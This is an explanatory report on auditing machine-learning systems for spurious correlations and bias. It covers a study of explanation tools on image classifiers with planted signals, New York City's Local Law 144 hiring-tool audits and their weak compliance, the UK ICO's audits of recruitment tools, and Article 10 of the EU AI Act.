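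DeGrave and colleagues call for routine reporting of details about patients, hospitals and image processing. These details help experts predict misleading links and let developers adjust for them during training. Documentation would also have answered some open questions in the two main cases. A datasheet for Amazon's tool would have shown what label the models learned to predict, and fuller disclosure by pollsters would have shown the AAPOR committee which 2016 polls were weighted by education.

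A datasheet is limited by what its makers know, and it can't replace the other checks, which have different requirements and detect different faults.

| Check | Data needed | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with a population | Traits of the people in the dataset and in a benchmark population | Missing or overrepresented groups |
| Tabulate labels against features | Labels, features and the source of each example | Unexpected links between a feature and the label |
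| Predict a protected trait | The trait for at least a sample of people | Proxies that remain after someone deletes the trait |
| Train on part of the input | Labelled examples with separable parts | Clues that make the intended information unnecessary |
| Look for clusters of errors | A trained model and held-out examples, including exceptions | Kinds of case in which the model does badly |
| Inspect what drives decisions | A trained model and examples that the auditor can edit | Reliance on irrelevant features |
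| Test on data from elsewhere | Labelled examples from a new source | Links and calibration that hold only at the original source |
| Check the label | A second measure of the intended concept | A label that means different things for different groups |

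## What audits miss, and what legally required audits have shown

Auditors cannot count people by a trait that nobody recorded. Several pollsters in 2016 did not ask about education, so an auditor with their interviews could have counted respondents by age, gender and region without learning that too many were graduates.

Guessing a missing trait is a poor substitute for recording it, because wrong guesses can hide part of a gap. Suppose a hiring tool advances 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women from a pool with equal numbers of each, and an auditor who guesses gender from first names is wrong about one person in ten. If the wrong guesses are unrelated to the tool's decisions, 49 percent of the supposed men and 41 percent of the supposed women will advance, so the auditor will find a gap of 8 points instead of 10.

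### A skew that has done no harm yet

An audit of the 2012 polls would probably have passed them even if every pollster had recorded education, because the surplus of graduates in the samples caused little error that year.

The auditor could have warned that the surplus of graduates would matter if they began to vote differently from other people. But samples are skewed on many traits, and the auditor would have had to guess which one would divide voters next.

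### Which correlations are wrong

In the invented hiring record, the company hired 10 percent of the women and 20 percent of the men. Biased recruiters could have caused this gap, but it could also have arisen because the women had less of the experience the company required. An auditor with data on experience could compare men and women with equal amounts of it. If the gap disappeared, the auditor would still have to decide whether the job needed that experience and whether women had had a fair chance to get it.

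Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, accept that an expert in the subject must make the final judgement on whether a correlation is spurious. One of their examples is a hospital's tag on an X-ray of a child's hand, which has no clinical bearing on the child's age even if it predicts the age perfectly. They asked whether tools that explain a model's decisions could at least alert someone to such a tag when they weren't looking for it.

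### Explanation tools and unknown faults

They trained image classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They planted a signal in the training images of one class, which was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They called a model faulty if adding the signal to images it had assigned to other classes switched its answer to that class more than 85 percent of the time. They called a model sound if this happened less than 10 percent of the time for every signal.

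The researchers tested saliency maps, concept tools and influence rankings. Concept tools measure how strongly the output responds to an idea the user supplies, such as stripes. Influence rankings list the training images that most affected a prediction.

Saliency maps worked fairly well when the researchers knew about the tag and used images that contained it. The researchers scored each map on its similarity to an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. On this scale, two random images score almost zero, and anything above 0.75 is high. On the bone-age task, the four mapping methods averaged between 0.65 and 0.81. But they also scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for sound models that ignored the tag, so a highlighted tag doesn't prove that a model relies on it. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

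To imitate an auditor who doesn't know about the tag, the researchers compared maps from faulty and sound models on clean images. On the bone-age task, the similarity was 0.75 for one method and between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other three. By the paper's guide, scores below 0.4 indicate only weak similarity, so three of the four methods produced noticeably different maps for faulty models. However, an auditor usually has one model and no sound copy to compare it with, and a map of a clean image can't highlight a tag that isn't in it.

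The researchers also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
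|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence rankings | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and the concept scores tended to reject the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the tools works for someone who doesn't know what to look for. The ratings support a slightly milder conclusion, that the tools gave people without a warning some doubts, but not enough to make them reject the model. Among these people, those who saw saliency maps or concept scores rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one, while those who saw only predictions rated the two the same.

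*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. According to its subtitle, some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown spurious correlations. The paper also compares explanations from faulty and sound models. If they differ, the explanations contain information about the fault, but a person with only one model may still be unable to see it.

Newer tools have had mixed results. The audio pipeline described earlier found most of the planted shortcuts without any prior information about them. Delzer and Bender had less success with automatic grouping of saliency maps, but knew of no broadly suitable alternative except labelling the images by hand.

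### Whether imperfect audits are worth doing

Defenders of audits can accept all these limits and still argue that finding some faults is better than finding none. The pneumonia experiments support this argument, because networks did better on X-rays from other hospitals when the researchers equalised disease rates between the two hospitals in the training set.

Finding only some of the spurious features helps less when others can replace them. In the invented hiring record, an auditor who found only the word "women's" would have achieved little, because the name of a sport restored most of the penalty. An audit can also do harm if an employer stops looking because the result was clean.

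Defenders also argue that repeated monitoring after release can catch what a single check misses, and the arithmetic supports this. In the earlier example, a tool shortlists 5 percent of men but, because of a hidden penalty, only 2.6 percent of women. Among 20 female applicants, it would shortlist about 0.5 women on average instead of 1, a difference nobody would notice. Among 2,000, it would shortlist about 52 instead of 100, and chance alone would rarely cause a shortfall of even 20.

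Election polls are the best-documented case of repeated checking. The review after 2016 identified the missing education weights only after they had skewed that year's polls. It led to a repair, but the repair didn't prevent the error of 2020. For hiring tools, evidence could have come from New York City, where the law requires a new audit every year.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, which passed in 2021 and took effect in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it every year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

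The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and a tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. Each group's ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so the men's is 0.5/0.5 = 1 and the women's is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies use, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence that a selection method may be harming a group. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

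Unlike a name-swap test, the ratio doesn't compare equally qualified people. It can be low for a fair tool if one group of applicants is less qualified, and high for a biased tool if the group it penalises is better qualified. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool works. A tool that advanced people at random would have ratios close to 1, so this test could not have exposed the near-random recommendations that Dastin's sources described at Amazon. The law also leaves out age and disability, both at issue in the Workday lawsuit.

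If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers often select far fewer than half of their applicants, so this comparison can hide a larger gap at the cutoff they use. Suppose 80 percent of applicants are men, and men's and women's scores would follow the same bell curve, but the tool subtracts 0.2 standard deviations from every woman's score. About 52 percent of men and 44 percent of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer sets a cutoff for interviews that 5 percent of men reach, only 3.25 percent of women reach it, and the ratio falls to 0.65.

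### How many employers complied

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, asked 155 students to search for audits as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit report and 13 a notice to applicants. Of the 267 advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published a report and 12 a notice.

These counts don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides whether its own use meets this definition, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. When Wright and colleagues contacted the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that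 an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But employers have a reason to withhold bad results, since a low ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost more than the city's fines of $500 to $1,500 a day. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

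Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits, published up to November 2024, and found that 53 percent included at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the nine in 386 found in the earlier study, where the reports had about 30 ratios each. If each ratio had a 2.3 percent chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about half of such reports would include one. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race, or race and sex together, rather than sex alone.

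### What the published audits leave out

In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has *n* known applicants, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

In the example with 100 men and 100 women, suppose another 20 applicants, all women, didn't state their sex. If the tool rejected all 20, the women's rate is 40/120, or 33 percent, and their impact ratio is 0.67 instead of 0.8. If it advanced all 20, the ratio is 1.

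By this method, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case because it assigns every unknown applicant to whichever group is being examined. When the researchers assumed that unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as known ones, the figure was 28 percent.

An employer can also use an audit that contains little or none of the employer's own data, because the law lets auditors pool records from several customers of the same tool. Pooling can hide bias. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two roles. For one role the tool advances 20 Black and 40 white applicants, and for the other it advances 40 Black and 20 white applicants. In each role, the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.5, but in the pooled data both groups advance at 30%, so the ratio is 1. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't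 mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study in which hiring tools could pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

If a tool has too little historical data, the auditor may use test data, as 16 percent of the reports did. Some auditors generated applicants' scores at random. Random scores give every group about the same selection rate, whatever the real tool does, so such an audit can't show whether the tool is biased. Auditors may also leave out some historical data, such as particular periods, if they disclose the omission. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules let the auditor or a standards body decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

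Repeating the audits each year has revealed little so far. Gerchick and colleagues found matching 2024 reports for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of the new reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the old ones. Without version numbers, readers couldn't tell whether a changed ratio reflected a different tool or different applicants. Because of these gaps, the results are only weak evidence against repeated monitoring.

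### Enforcement in New York

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly in response to complaints. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

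The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It refused to research why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had listed. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

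The department has since changed. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm alert from November, describes a bigger budget, more staff, a new research division and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. It lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but they would still measure only what the law requires.

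### The UK regulator's audits

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, audited several developers and providers of AI recruitment tools between August 2023 and May 2024, with their consent. It published the results as *AI tools in recruitment* (2024). The audits covered software for finding, screening and selecting candidates. Inside Privacy's *ICO Audit on AI Recruitment Tools* notes that the audits excluded generative AI and tools that process biometric data.

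Some tools inferred candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names, and some let recruiters filter candidates by protected traits, according to BCLP's *AI Tools in Recruitment* (2024). Such a filter can discriminate without a spurious correlation, and an impact ratio pooled across many employers could easily hide its effect. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Audit of AI Recruitment Tools* adds that the auditors found a lack of accuracy testing and unnecessary collection of personal data. They issued 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes.

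The ICO announced that the companies had accepted every recommendation in full or in part. This is some of the better evidence that partial detection is useful, because the auditors found specific faults and the companies agreed to act. It doesn't show that the tools became fairer, because that would require measurements before and after the changes. Companies that agree to an audit may also be more careful than those that refuse.

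### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Unlike New York's law, which concerns a tool's results, Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets requirements for the data used to train and test systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those used in hiring. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. They must also suit the setting in which people will use the system.

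Developers must keep track of where their data came from and how they labelled and cleaned it. They must state their assumptions about what the data is supposed to measure. They must also look for biases likely to lead to discrimination, take steps to prevent or reduce those biases, and identify gaps in the data.

The requirement most relevant to a case like Amazon's is to state what the data measure, since a developer would have to say what the label is and why it should track ability. The other standards are easier to meet without fixing the problem. Mostly male résumés can be representative of a company's applicants, and a biased hiring decision isn't an error in the data if the company recorded it correctly. Whether such a fault is caught under Article 10 will depend on how hard developers look for bias and how strictly regulators check.

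The Act also addresses the problem of unrecorded traits. European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity and health, which auditors may need to compare groups. Article 10 originally let developers of high-risk systems use it to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment published in July 2026 extends this permission to other AI systems and models. The extension doesn't require anyone to check for bias. Before using sensitive data, developers must consider synthetic or less sensitive data. They must also limit access to the sensitive data and delete it promptly.

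The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties, which would otherwise have begun on 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that they will apply to employment systems from 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, they will apply from 2 August 2028. A hiring tool on the market before December 2027 will have to comply only if its maker substantially modifies it afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
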